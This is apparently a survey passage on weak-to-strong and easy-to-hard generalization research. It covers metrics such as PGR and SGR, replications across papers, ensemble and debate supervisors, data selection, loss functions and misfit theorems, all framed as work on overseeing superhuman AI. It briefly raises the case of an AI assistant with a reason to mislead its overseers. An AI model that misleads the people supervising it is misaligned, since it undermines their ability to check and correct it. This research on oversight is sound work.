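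Experimenters can tell these students apart by measuring how often each agrees with the supervisor, which is 85% of the time for the first and 35% for the second. Burns and colleagues found that after plain fine-tuning, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, a sign that students were copying errors. The confidence loss lowered agreement mainly by reducing this copying. In a handful of cases, students matched the correct answers better than they matched the labels they had learned from. Calculating agreement requires only the two models' predictions on the test set, so a paper can easily report it alongside the PGR.

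PGR requires an answer key, and without one it is much harder to tell whether a student has succeeded. When a second audience member raised this with Burns, he suspected that unsupervised checks could help. One idea was to check whether the training allows several solutions with very different predictions, in which case nobody should trust the result. Burns described this as mostly future work. EleutherAI's own results varied between datasets, which led it to the stricter conclusion that even if a model happens to generalize well, someone has to verify this with a signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision.

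*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) made some progress on predicting students' performance without labels. Its measure compares the two models' internal representations to estimate roughly how much the strong model could learn that the weak one cannot. The measure correlated strongly with students' performance in three sets of experiments, including one in which 28 smaller language models supervised Qwen-7B. Each set kept the strong model fixed and varied only the supervisor, so the results support using the measure to choose among supervisors, but not to certify a particular student. The researchers also needed correct labels to establish the correlation.

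### Comparing scores between papers

Using the same flawed score in every paper still has advantages over using a different score in each, because it makes replications easy to compare. For example, in an image experiment by Burns and colleagues, AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, supervised two newer models. The paper reports PGRs of 0.58 and 0.42, but the accuracies published with the code give 0.67 and 0.57 for the same pairs. Both students clearly beat AlexNet in both sets of results, so the basic effect held up, but its size changed even though the students' accuracies shifted by only 1.2 and 2.4 points. In both sets, the student with the lower PGR was also more accurate, because its ceiling was higher. For both reasons, a paper should print the three accuracies used to calculate the PGR next to it.

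PGRs are harder to compare when papers use different models and data. In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024), Pythia-1.4B supervised Qwen-7B on text classification. The student scored 77.5% ± 0.9 points against a ceiling of 89.8%, for a PGR of 0.42 ± 0.04. Working back from these figures, the supervisor's accuracy was about 68.5% and the gap was 21 points. Dividing 0.9 by 21 gives the published margin of 0.04. Wen and colleagues tuned existing methods on chat preferences with other models, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23.

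The supervisors, students, ceilings and tasks all differ, so the scores don't show that the first paper had a better method. Wen and colleagues deliberately made their datasets hard, and included test data from sources that the models had not trained on. The best results, 0.83 in the Bayesian paper and 0.97 for Wen and colleagues' agents, are just as hard to rank. The 0.83 is the average of five PGRs for a student with five supervisors, one PGR for each supervisor. EleutherAI's scores differ too, because it calculated PGR from ROC AUC instead of accuracy. ROC AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

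Comparisons within a single paper are much sounder. With the same student and task, combining labels from five supervisors instead of using one raised the PGR from 0.42 to at least 0.63, a difference several times the published margins. Wen and colleagues could compare 0.97 with 0.23 because they had rerun the older methods on their own models and data. A group claiming an improvement over an earlier paper has to do the same, because a difference from the old paper's PGR may reflect changes in the experiment as much as in the method.

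## Training on easy problems and testing on hard ones

An easy-to-hard experiment needs one language model and a set of questions with known answers and some measure of difficulty. ARC, a public collection of American school science questions for grades 3 to 8, has both. An experimenter might call grades 3 to 5 easy and grade 8 hard, and leave out the grades in between. The experimenter then trains one copy of the model on easy questions with their answers and another on the same number of hard ones. Both copies and the original model then answer new hard questions. If the copy trained on easy questions does as well as the one trained on hard questions, the experimenter could have done without the answers to the hard training questions.

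The design suits small labs because teachers and examiners have already sorted the questions by difficulty and written the answer key. The lab has no weak supervisor to train, so it does not need two models of very different ability. If a dataset lacks difficulty labels, the lab may be able to download some. *Easy2Hard-Bench* (2024) provides numerical difficulty scores for six datasets, including mathematics problems, programming problems and chess puzzles. It calculates the scores from records of people's attempts at the problems or from language models' results on a public leaderboard.

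### Easy examples, college questions

The grade cutoffs above come from *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, which Hase, Bansal and colleagues released in January 2024. They worked mainly with Llama-2-70B, an open model from 2023, and used four public datasets: ARC, high-school and college science questions from the exam collection MMLU, yes-or-no trivia from StrategyQA, and grade-school word problems from GSM8K.

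Difficulty can mean several things, so Hase and colleagues used seven measures. Six describe difficulty for people: grade level, an expert's rating, the kind of thinking required, the length of the question, the length of the answer, and the number of reasoning steps. The seventh reflects how poorly a group of smaller language models predicted the answer. For almost every measure, Llama-2-70B did worse on the questions rated harder, but the measures were only weakly correlated with one another.

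The researchers gave the model up to ten solved examples in its prompt, fine-tuned it on 160 examples, or trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. They scored the results with the supervision gap recovered (SGR):

SGR = (easy − unsupervised) / (hard − unsupervised)

All three terms are accuracies on hard test questions. "Easy" and "hard" refer to the training examples, and "unsupervised" means the model gets none. If the model scores 50% without examples, 59% with easy ones and 60% with hard ones, the SGR is 0.9. The PGR uses a weaker model's accuracy as its baseline, whereas the SGR uses the same model's accuracy without examples. Hase and colleagues preferred this baseline because their large model could do far better without examples than a smaller model could with training.

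The SGR was usually between 70% and 100%. The table lists some of the results for examples in the prompt, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Dataset | Easy examples | Hard test questions | SGR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC | Grades 3–5 | Grade 8 | 0.96 ± 0.10 |
| MMLU | High school | College | 0.97 ± 0.59 |
| StrategyQA | 1–2 facts to combine | 4–5 facts | 0.72 ± 0.93 |
| GSM8K | 2–3 reasoning steps | 6–11 steps | 0.79 ± 0.60 |

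Only the ARC figure is precise. The StrategyQA interval runs from −0.21 to 1.65, so easy examples could have been useless or much better than hard ones. Across all difficulty levels, examples in the prompt raised accuracy by about 9 points on MMLU and 10 on StrategyQA. With only 603 hard questions on MMLU and 427 on StrategyQA, those gains are too small to reliably estimate what share of them easy examples can provide.

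Hase and colleagues think that the examples given to a model draw out knowledge from pretraining, and that easy examples do this about as well as hard ones. Ten examples can hardly teach a model college physics. On GSM8K, eight worked examples raised accuracy from 5% to 56%, which is also hard to explain as new learning. The examples might only have shown the model what an answer should look like. To check, the researchers wrote prompts with trivially simple questions in the same format. Accuracy on hard questions still depended on which questions the prompt contained, so format was not the whole explanation.

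They also compared easy and hard data on the same budget. Assuming a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one, linear probes trained on twice as many easy examples usually did better on hard questions than probes trained on the hard examples. On MMLU, easy data also gave better results when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong. Someone who wants a model to answer specialist questions may therefore get better results by collecting simpler questions to train it on.

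The advantage shrank as the training questions got easier. Training on high-school examples recovered 97% of the gap on college science, compared with 74% for eighth-grade examples and 57% for third-grade examples. The third- and eighth-grade questions came from ARC rather than MMLU, so the style of the questions changed along with the difficulty.

### An evaluator that learned from easy mathematics

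In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues asked whether a model trained on easy problems can judge solutions to hard ones, even if it struggles to write them. They used MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems in five difficulty levels. They gave the models solutions to the easy problems (levels 1 to 3) but only the questions for the hard ones (levels 4 and 5).

The researchers trained two models, a generator and an evaluator, both starting from Llemma, an open mathematics model with 7 or 34 billion parameters. The generator learned to write solutions to easy problems. The evaluator, a reward model, learned from labels that marked each step of such solutions as right or wrong. A hard problem may have more steps, but the evaluator can still check them one at a time.

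The evaluator can be used for weighted voting, in which the generator writes many solutions to a problem, the evaluator scores each, and the final answer with the highest total score wins. With 1,024 solutions per problem, the 34-billion-parameter model got 52.5% of 500 test problems right. A simple majority vote over 256 solutions reached at most 46.0%, though some of the difference may come from the extra solutions. According to Sun and colleagues, the evaluator helped most on hard problems.

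There was a similar benefit in programming. A 34-billion-parameter model fully solved 10 of 300 interview-level problems when it wrote one solution per problem, and 32 when it wrote 16 per problem and an evaluator trained only on introductory problems chose one.

The evaluator can also supply the reward for reinforcement learning. In the paper's main result with this method, a 7-billion-parameter generator given human supervision only on easy problems solved 34.0% of the 500 problems, slightly above the previous best of 33.0% for a model trained on all levels. However, most of the improvement was on easy problems. The next table converts the published percentages for one of the two training datasets into numbers of problems.

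| Training of the 7-billion-parameter generator | Easy problems solved (of 238) | Hard problems solved (of 262) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning on easy solutions | 67 | 32 |
| Then reinforcement learning on easy problems, with their answers | 100 | 37 |
| Or on all problems, with the easy-trained evaluator and easy answers | 108 | 39 |
| Or on all problems, with all the answers | 100 | 28 |

After reinforcement learning with the evaluator, the generator solved 41 more easy problems and seven more hard ones. The hard score varies by about six problems by chance, so a gain of seven is weak evidence of progress. On the other dataset, which produced the 34.0%, the number of hard problems solved rose from 39 to 42. The table supports the claim that easy supervision worked at least as well as full supervision, but neither enabled the generator to solve many hard problems.

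The training also depended slightly on answers to hard problems, because Sun and colleagues decided when to stop by checking accuracy on 500 validation problems from all five levels. Burns and colleagues called this kind of stopping rule cheating.

The paper reports no gap-recovered score, because models trained only on easy problems sometimes beat models trained on all the problems. The score uses the latter's performance as its ceiling, which in those cases would have been lower than the easy-only result.

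### Ten levels instead of two

The most direct challenge to both papers came from Brown and Harvard universities. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, measured difficulty by how language models perform and ignored human opinion. They collected the published results of more than 4,000 models on each of six datasets and analyzed them with item response theory, which exam designers use to compare questions and students. In the version they chose,

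probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly when its ability equals the question's difficulty, and a 73% chance when its ability is one unit higher. The calculation estimates all the abilities and difficulties together by finding the values that best fit the data on which models answered which questions correctly.

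Kordi and colleagues then divided each dataset into ten bins of equal size, from easiest to hardest. They fine-tuned a model on one bin, tested it on the other nine and compared the results with its accuracy before fine-tuning. They repeated this for every bin and each of seven models, which had 1 to 14 billion parameters.

Training helped most on bins of similar difficulty, and the benefit shrank as the difficulty gap grew. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the easiest bin did well on neighboring bins but poorly from the sixth bin onward. When the gap was large, accuracy sometimes fell below its level before training. Training on hard questions did not reliably help with easy ones either. Kordi and colleagues concluded that the earlier papers may have overestimated transfer. They suggested three reasons: the papers used human difficulty, split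 it coarsely into two or three levels, and in some cases chose a narrow set of tasks.

Drops below a model's starting performance may have other causes. When Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned models on the solutions supplied with MATH, every model got worse, so they had to use correct solutions written by Qwen and Llama models instead. If the unfamiliar writing style of the supplied solutions caused this, style could also explain some of the drops on other datasets.

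### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement is explained by how much harder the test questions are than the training questions. Hase and colleagues saw the SGR fall as the training questions got easier, and Kordi and colleagues describe their results as consistent with this. *The Generalization Spectrum* (2026) found a similar pattern when it varied how closely test problems resembled the training problems. Gains shrank as the resemblance weakened, and all the training methods performed similarly on the problems least like the training set. So a paper that splits its data into "easy" and "hard" may be testing only a small difference in difficulty.

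But distance cannot explain why the results on ARC differ. Hase and colleagues recovered 96% of the gap there, whereas Kordi and colleagues found almost no gain between any two bins, even adjacent ones. This is probably because they started with different kinds of models. Hase and colleagues used Llama-2-70B, a raw pretrained model, so a few examples could draw out a lot of unused ability. Kordi and colleagues used models already trained to follow instructions. If hard examples don't improve such a model either, the denominator of the SGR is close to zero, and the experiment provides little evidence about whether easy examples are a good substitute for hard ones.

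Pikus, Tiwari and Ye's *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) provides good evidence that the model matters. They trained several models on either the easiest or the hardest tenth of GSM8K, ranking questions for each model by how often it already got them right. Their training method, GRPO, has the model write several answers to each question and rewards those that score above their average. The table shows the gains on GSM8K's test set, which contains questions of all difficulties. The last column, the easy gain divided by the hard gain, is roughly equivalent to the SGR.

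| Model | Gain from easiest tenth | Gain from hardest tenth | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 points | 34.2 points | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 points | 39.4 points | 0.21 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 points | 37.3 points | 0.40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 points | 40.3 points | 0.91 |

With the same dataset and method, training on easy questions was almost no help to Qwen3-4B but helped Llama-3.1-8B nearly as much as training on hard ones. Pikus and colleagues attribute this to GRPO, which learns by comparing each answer in a group with the group's average. If every answer is correct, none is better than average and the model learns nothing. Qwen3-4B soon got all the easy questions right, while Llama-3.1-8B, which started out much weaker on GSM8K, kept making mistakes it could learn from. The researchers also report that only training on hard questions improved results on a much harder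 mathematics exam, but the exam had 15 questions and the improvement was one more correct answer.

The training method also matters. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on small planning problems and tested them on larger ones. Every method helped except plain supervised fine-tuning, the only method Kordi and colleagues used. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports strong transfer between easy and hard tasks when agents learn by reinforcement within a single environment. In one simulated world, training only on easy tasks scored 1.3 points higher than training only on hard ones. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) had a teacher model correct students' own attempts and found that this could work with either grade-school or very hard mathematics problems, though a varied mixture was generally better than either.

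Reinforcement learning does not guarantee transfer, though. *POPE* (2026) mixed 256 easy problems with 256 hard ones that the model could rarely solve. The model improved faster at first but ended up solving fewer of the hard problems than when it trained only on those. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) had more success by rewriting hard problems in easier formats, and what the model learned from these versions carried over to the originals. That method still needs the correct answers to the hard problems.

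The evidence that the difficulty measure is responsible is weaker. Kordi and colleagues show convincingly that people and models find different questions hard. A third-grade question about what happens to a rolling ball pushed in the direction it is already moving was in the hardest bin, and both Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B got it wrong. An eighth-grade question about the drawbacks of dams was in the easiest bin. If an "easy" training set chosen by people contains many questions that are hard for models, the difficulty gap between training and test questions is smaller for the model. However, the SGR also stayed high when Hase and colleagues used their model-based measure, though this result is not conclusive because the measure relied on four small models and a coarse split.

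Model-based difficulty also has a drawback, because it changes as models improve. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained linear probes to predict a problem's difficulty from a model's internal activations. The probes predicted human difficulty ratings well, but predicted ratings derived from models much less well. As one small model improved through reinforcement learning, its activations predicted human difficulty better and model-based difficulty worse. However, Kordi and colleagues checked their scores on two newer models, and the models' accuracy still fell from the easier bins to the harder ones.

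On this evidence, the gap in difficulty between training and test questions and the choice of starting model explain more of the disagreement than the difficulty measure does. A small lab could test this by running both the raw and the instruction-tuned version of one model on the ten difficulty bins from Kordi and colleagues. For each hard bin, it would compare training on easy questions, training on hard ones and no training. It could then repeat the runs with the same questions sorted by grade level.

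### What school exams leave out

For overseeing superhuman models, difficulty for humans is a more relevant measure than difficulty for models, even if it predicts models' mistakes poorly, because people's abilities limit which examples they can label. Sorting questions by model difficulty tests more cleanly how far learning transfers, but it treats the rolling-ball question as too hard to supervise, even though any teacher could label it.

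The mismatch between human and model difficulty could help with real oversight. If many of the tasks people can label are hard for the model, training on them would expose it to more hard tasks than human difficulty ratings suggest. It is unclear whether this would hold for problems beyond all human experts, because grade levels only compare tasks that some people can do.

People have already answered all the hard questions in these experiments. Hase and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to questions such as unsolved scientific problems, for which almost no amount of human effort yields a reliable label. A college physics question is hard for a third-grader, but it uses concepts and methods that textbooks explain. A new scientific problem may require ideas that appear in no training example, easy or hard.

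Pretraining leakage could also inflate the SGR. Hase and colleagues could not rule it out for any of their datasets, and one of their models, Qwen-72B, appeared to have trained on StrategyQA. A model that has memorized the answers to hard questions needs only a cue to produce them, and easy examples can provide that cue as well as hard ones. A lab can reduce the risk by writing new questions or using exams published after the model's training cutoff, but it loses some of the convenience of ready-made datasets.

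Exam questions also have definite answers, unlike the fuzzy tasks that concern Bowkis and colleagues. These researchers discuss the hope that training on a growing range of checkable tasks will also improve performance on research judgments that are hard to check. Models' progress in writing is poor evidence that skills transfer to tasks people cannot judge. Although good writing has no answer key, people can judge it fairly reliably, so developers can train models on that feedback directly.

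Transfer can also fail because a model trained on easy questions learns to follow a feature that usually accompanies the truth, such as whether someone agrees with a statement. Standard datasets can hide this failure. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets to expose it. Their easy-to-hard method was a linear probe trained on simple labeled statements to recognize truth. They compared it with methods that use no labels.

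Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the researchers added a character who agreed with a randomly chosen one of two solutions to a GSM8K problem. On public statements, including those by politicians, the easy-to-hard probe's predictions matched a statement's political leaning better than its factual accuracy, even when the prompt asked about accuracy. On a mixture of mathematics and political opinions, none of the methods that worked without hard labels was much less confident about the opinions than about the mathematics, even though the opinions have no correct answer.

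The probe did better at telling malicious computer commands from safe ones. Canavan and colleagues measured this with ROC AUC (guessing scores 0.5). When nearly all the available commands were safe, the methods that learned from them without labels scored at most 0.75. The imbalance did not affect the probe, because it had learned from a separate set of easy statements. It scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model and 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter model, the size a small lab is more likely to use.

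## How changing one part produces a new paper

A group that has run one weak-to-strong experiment has already done most of the work for the next. It can keep the models, the datasets, the three training runs and the gap-recovered score, replace one component, and see whether the student improves. The result is a variant paper, meaning one that keeps the experimental design and changes a single part. Four parts are easy to replace:

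| Part | Original choice | Possible replacement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of the labels | One small fine-tuned model | Several small models, or one that gets help from a larger model |
| Choice of examples | Everything in the student's half of the data | Examples that are likely to teach the student something new |
| Loss function | Cross-entropy, with or without the confidence term | Another measure of the distance between student and supervisor |
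| Theoretical model | An informal explanation of why students improve | A simplified setting in which improvement can be proved |

Replacing the theoretical model may not require a GPU at all.

### More supervisors, or better-informed ones

In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024), Sang, Wang and colleagues at Beijing Jiaotong University changed the source of the labels. They expected students to learn more from more accurate supervisors, so they looked for ways to improve a supervisor without making it bigger. They tested only on the science questions in SciQ.

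They began with bagging, a standard technique that trains several copies of a model on different random samples of the training data and combines their predictions by vote. The table gives accuracies in percent.

| Supervisor | Supervisor's accuracy | GPT-2-medium as student | GPT-2-large as student | GPT-2-XL as student |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One GPT-2 | 66.1 | 65.9 | 67.6 | 68.2 |
| 17 copies of GPT-2, voting | 68.9 | 67.8 | 68.8 | 68.2 |
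| One GPT-2-medium | 69.4 | – | 71.7 | 73.0 |
| 7 copies of GPT-2-medium, voting | 71.4 | – | 72.7 | 73.8 |

Voting made the GPT-2 supervisor 2.8 points more accurate, while its three students, from smallest to largest, gained 1.9, 1.2 and 0 points. With 2,000 test items, each accuracy has a standard error of about one point, so this is only weak evidence that larger students benefit less. Sang and colleagues suspect that the gap between GPT-2 and the largest student was too wide for better labels to help.

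These figures also show why PGR is awkward for papers about labels. Before the vote, GPT-2-large beat its supervisor by 1.5 points. After the vote, it was more accurate but 0.1 points behind its supervisors, so its PGR fell from positive to slightly negative. PGR uses the supervisor's accuracy as its baseline, and better labels raise that baseline along with the student's accuracy. To show a gain, a paper has to measure both students against the original supervisor.

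Boosting, another standard technique, trains each new copy mainly on the examples that earlier copies got wrong. Here it changed the students' accuracies by less than a point in either direction, and by the third copy, one version was close to guessing.

Giving the supervisor an assistant produced a larger gain. For each question, Qwen-7B wrote background knowledge, which the supervisor, the much smaller Qwen-1.8B, read before judging the answer. The supervisor's accuracy rose from 67.6% to 74.9%, and that of a student built on Qwen-7B rose from 82.6% to 84.8%. Combining the labels from 11 such runs brought the supervisor to 76.8% and the student to 85.1%. Overall, the labels improved by 9.2 points and the student by 2.5.

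This experiment resembles a person working with an AI assistant more closely than the original did. But the same pretrained model served as assistant and student, so some of the improvement in the labels came from knowledge the student already had. The experiment also did not test an assistant with a reason to mislead anyone, which is the case that worries people about superhuman AI.

Debate is meant to counter misleading assistants by letting each side expose the other's errors. Sang and colleagues had two copies of Qwen-7B argue for and against each answer over three rounds, with Qwen-1.8B as the judge. Both the labels (66.7%) and the student (82.2%) got slightly worse. In one example, the proposed answer was that organic chemistry studies the chemistry of "hydrogen". Qwen-1.8B correctly rejected this when asked directly, but accepted it after reading the two arguments. Sang and colleagues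 blame the length of the arguments, the debaters' poor grasp of instructions, and a factual task that leaves little to debate.

*Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025), a paper from Alibaba, reports the opposite result. Somebody would have to run both versions of debate on the same models and data to resolve the conflict.

### Which examples the student sees

A group can also keep the same supervisor and change the training examples. Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, started from a simple account of how students learn things their supervisors do not know. Suppose film reviews can contain obvious cues, such as the word "terrible", and subtle ones, such as a remark that the reviewer kept checking the time. The supervisor recognizes only the obvious cues. If a review contains both, the supervisor labels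 it correctly because of "terrible", and the student can learn that checking the time is also a bad sign. The student can then judge a review that has only the subtle cue, where the supervisor would be guessing.

Shin and colleagues call the share of examples with both kinds of cue the overlap density. Nobody knows in advance which examples have both, so the researchers estimate the density in two steps. First, they assume that the examples on which the supervisor is least confident contain only subtle cues. Then, from the rest, they pick the examples whose representations are most similar to that group's, since these probably contain the subtle cue as well.

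In the experiments with language models, the researchers used the pair from EleutherAI's replication, with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student, on 19 datasets. They trained linear probes instead of fine-tuning the models. As they raised the share of overlapping examples in the training data, the student's accuracy generally rose. It could still fall below the supervisor's when a dataset had few such examples or the method for finding them was too noisy. In a simulation where the researchers knew which cues each example contained, the improvement came mainly from examples with only the hard cue. This is good evidence for the mechanism, since an improvement spread evenly over all examples would have had many other explanations.

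Shin and colleagues then turned the idea into a method for choosing data. They divided a dataset into two sources, one with 90% overlapping examples and one with 10%, and had an algorithm work out over 25 rounds which source to draw from. The published charts, averaged over 20 repetitions, show that this produced better students than drawing at random on Amazon product reviews and on DREAM, a dataset of questions about dialogues. They caution that they do not always expect such results.

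The test was favorable because real data sources rarely differ as much as 90% and 10%, and because the researchers built the two sources with the same detection method that the algorithm later used to tell them apart. The advice to look for better data before inventing another training method is plausible but needs to be tested on real sources.

Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, kept all the examples but used the supervisor's labels only where the student's own answers seemed unreliable. They trained the student, Qwen-14B, to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. If the predicted probability was above 80%, they used the student's answer as the training label. Otherwise they used the supervisor's label, adjusted toward the labels of similar questions. They built on OpenAI's code with its default settings and used three of its datasets: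 SciQ, the reading questions in BoolQ, and CosmosQA, which tests commonsense reasoning about short texts.

With Qwen-1.8B as the supervisor, the method raised the PGR from 45% to 71% on SciQ, from 18% to 41% on BoolQ and from 21% to 45% on CosmosQA, compared with plain fine-tuning on all the weak labels.

However, that baseline had less to learn from. Lang and colleagues taught the student to recognize when it is right by using school science questions with known answers from ARC. In a control experiment, they trained the student to predict its own correctness on ARC as a side task but kept all the weak labels unchanged. This alone brought the PGR to 64%, 33% and 30%. About three quarters of the improvement on SciQ and about two thirds on BoolQ therefore appeared without any label selection, which mattered most on CosmosQA.

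Using correct answers from another dataset is reasonable, because people overseeing real systems will be able to check some things. The method then depends on predicting the student's limits on tasks that people cannot check. Lang and colleagues tested this by training the predictor on ARC and applying it to other datasets. They describe the overall transfer as decent, but while the ROC AUC was 0.89 on SciQ, it was 0.48, no better than guessing, on GSM8K, the task least like the training questions. A predictor trained on GSM8K itself reached 0.69, which shows that some of the signal there could be learned.

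### Swapping the two sides of a loss function

For loss functions, the usual baseline is cross-entropy. As long as the supervisor's labels are fixed, minimizing cross-entropy amounts to minimizing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose that on a yes-or-no question the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of w and the student gives it s. Then

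forward KL = w · log(w / s) + (1 − w) · log((1 − w) / (1 − s))

reverse KL = s · log(s / w) + (1 − s) · log((1 − s) / (1 − w))

*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the standard forward loss with the reverse loss, which swaps the roles of student and supervisor.

Both losses are zero when the student agrees exactly with the supervisor, but they penalize disagreement differently. If the supervisor assigns a probability of 60% and the student 95%, forward KL is 0.56 and reverse KL is 0.33. If the supervisor assigns 95% and the student 60%, the values swap. Reverse KL therefore penalizes the student less than forward KL does when the student is confident and the supervisor is unsure, and more when the supervisor is confident and the student is unsure. This makes sense if the supervisor is usually right when it is confident.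 If it is often confidently wrong, reverse KL could make the student worse, as Yao and colleagues note.

They tested the idea on two public datasets of human and AI preferences between chatbot responses, one about harmlessness and one about helpfulness. Each run used 4,000 weakly labeled examples, and the researchers averaged the results over three seeds. Four sizes of GPT-2 gave six supervisor-student pairs, which made 12 settings across the two datasets. Reverse KL beat forward KL in all 12. If the losses were equally good and the settings independent, the probability of this would be 1 in 4,096. The settings share models and data, so the true odds are less extreme, but chance is still an unlikely explanation. The number of wins doesn't show how large the gains were, though, and the largest student had only 1.5 billion parameters.

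Reverse KL belongs to a large family of distance measures called f-divergences. Four months later, some of the same researchers tried six of them as losses in *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), using the same GPT-2 models and the same two datasets. With ordinary weak labels, most of the losses performed about as well as cross-entropy, though reverse KL and the sum of forward and reverse KL were somewhat more likely to beat it.

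The differences grew when the researchers deliberately inverted the supervisor's probability on a random share of the examples, so that 80% became 20%. With 10% to 40% of the labels inverted, a loss based on the Hellinger distance held up best, sometimes beating the runner-up by as much as 3 points. This result is useful for anyone with randomly damaged labels, but it provides little evidence about superhuman oversight. A weak supervisor's errors are not random and tend to fall on particular kinds of question, which makes them learnable and dangerous.

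At 50% inverted labels, reverse KL fell below cross-entropy in five of the six pairs on the harmlessness data. This is weak evidence about which loss is better, because labels carry almost no information when a random half of them are inverted, and all the students on that dataset scored between 26% and 45%, worse than guessing.

### Why disagreeing with the supervisor can be good

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) contains the best-known theorem about weak-to-strong experiments. The theorem links the student's improvement to its misfit, which is the distance between the trained student's predictions and the labels it trained on.

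The theorem concerns models that predict numbers, and it measures error as the average squared difference. Let f be the truth, w the supervisor's predictions and s the student's. The student can choose from some set of functions, and training finds the one closest to w. The theorem makes two assumptions about the set:

- It contains the truth.
- It is convex, meaning that a blend of any two functions in the set is also in the set.

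Under these assumptions,

error of w ≥ error of s + disagreement between s and w

The proof takes a few lines. Move the student a small fraction t of the way toward the truth, to s + t(f − s). This is a blend of s and f, so it is in the set, and it cannot be closer to w than s is. Writing E for the average over all inputs,

E(s + t(f − s) − w)² ≥ E(s − w)²

Multiply out the left side, subtract E(s − w)² from both sides and divide by t:

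2 · E[(s − w)(f − s)] + t · E(f − s)² ≥ 0

This holds however small t is, so E[(s − w)(f − s)] cannot be negative. Now split the supervisor's error into two steps, from w to s and from s to f:

E(w − f)² = E(w − s)² + E(s − f)² + 2 · E[(s − w)(f − s)]

The last term is zero or positive, so dropping it gives the inequality. Geometrically, the supervisor, student and truth form a triangle with an angle of at least 90 degrees at the student, so the squared distance from supervisor to truth is at least the sum of the squares of the other two sides.

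If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the disagreement is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. These are squared errors, not shares of wrong answers.

A small example shows where the gain comes from. The inputs are −1, 0 and 1, and the true values are the same. The supervisor predicts −1, 0.6 and 0.4. The student can only fit straight lines through the origin, and the line closest to the supervisor's predictions has a slope of 0.7, so the student predicts −0.7, 0 and 0.7. The supervisor's mean squared error is 0.24, the student's is 0.06, and the mean squared difference between their predictions is 0.18. The student avoids the supervisor's error at 0 because every line through the origin is correct there. It still learns a slope that is too small, because a line through the origin can reproduce that part of the supervisor's error.

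The gain therefore depends on what the student cannot imitate. A student able to represent any function would copy the supervisor perfectly, so the disagreement would be zero and the theorem would guarantee no gain. This is an odd way to model a "strong" student, and it is worrying for superhuman oversight because a more capable system may well be better at representing human errors.

The disagreement can be measured without an answer key, which would make the inequality very useful if its assumptions held. In practice, most of them fail to some degree:

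- The set of functions is convex if researchers freeze the large model and train only a linear final layer. In full fine-tuning it generally is not, because the average of two networks' predictions need not match any single network of that size.
- The truth is in the set only if pretraining has already given the model everything it needs for the task.
- Training finds the closest function only with unlimited data and perfect optimization. Actual experiments use a few thousand examples and often stop early on purpose.
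- The tasks in these experiments are mostly yes-or-no questions, and the usual loss is cross-entropy instead of squared error.

Without the assumptions, disagreement is ambiguous. A student that invents new errors also disagrees with its supervisor.

Later work relaxed the assumptions one at a time. Charikar and colleagues themselves proved a second version for a truth outside the set and a limited number of examples. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the inequality to classification. They also weakened the convexity assumption by letting the student be a blend of k models, at the price of an error term that shrinks as k grows. Yao and colleagues proved a very similar result for classification independently and at about the same time. In their version,

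KL(truth, student) ≤ KL(truth, supervisor) − KL(student, supervisor)

The last term is the reverse KL that the student minimizes in training, so the theorem gives a reason for choosing that loss. Yao and colleagues also allow for limited data and an imperfect strong ceiling, each adding an error term. They acknowledge that the assumptions may not hold for large language models.

Both papers on loss functions also prove a limit in the other direction. The student's error differs from the supervisor's by at most a constant times the square root of their disagreement, so a student that agrees with its supervisor almost everywhere cannot be much better.

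These results describe the student at the end of training. In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) analyzed the training step by step in a two-layer network. Their student starts out knowing roughly where to look for the relevant feature, which stands in for pretraining, and the supervisor's outputs guide it to the feature. They proved that the number of examples required depends on the size of the region that pretraining has narrowed down, not on the full size of the input. Learning the new task this way also left the student's other abilities mostly intact. Awano and Suzuki tested the results only on synthetic data. Their model is still much simpler than a language model, but it is closer than a model with a linear student to the usual explanation, that weak labels draw out what the student already knows.

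### Running the old methods again

Improvements are only progress if they still work on other models or produce larger gains when combined. EleutherAI provides the clearest evidence about other models because it tested other people's ideas as well as its own. The basic effect held up on all 21 datasets that left any room for improvement, with Llama 3 8B outperforming its supervisor, Qwen1.5 0.5B.

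The modifications did not do so well. EleutherAI tried the following:

- **New labels from the student.** The trained student relabeled its own training data, and a fresh copy learned from the new labels. Two rounds of this brought no consistent gain.
- **Other loss functions.** These were the confidence loss, a version that uses the student's unrounded guesses, and one that trains only on examples where the student is unsure. None was convincingly better than cross-entropy, not even the confidence loss with its 16 wins on 21 datasets.
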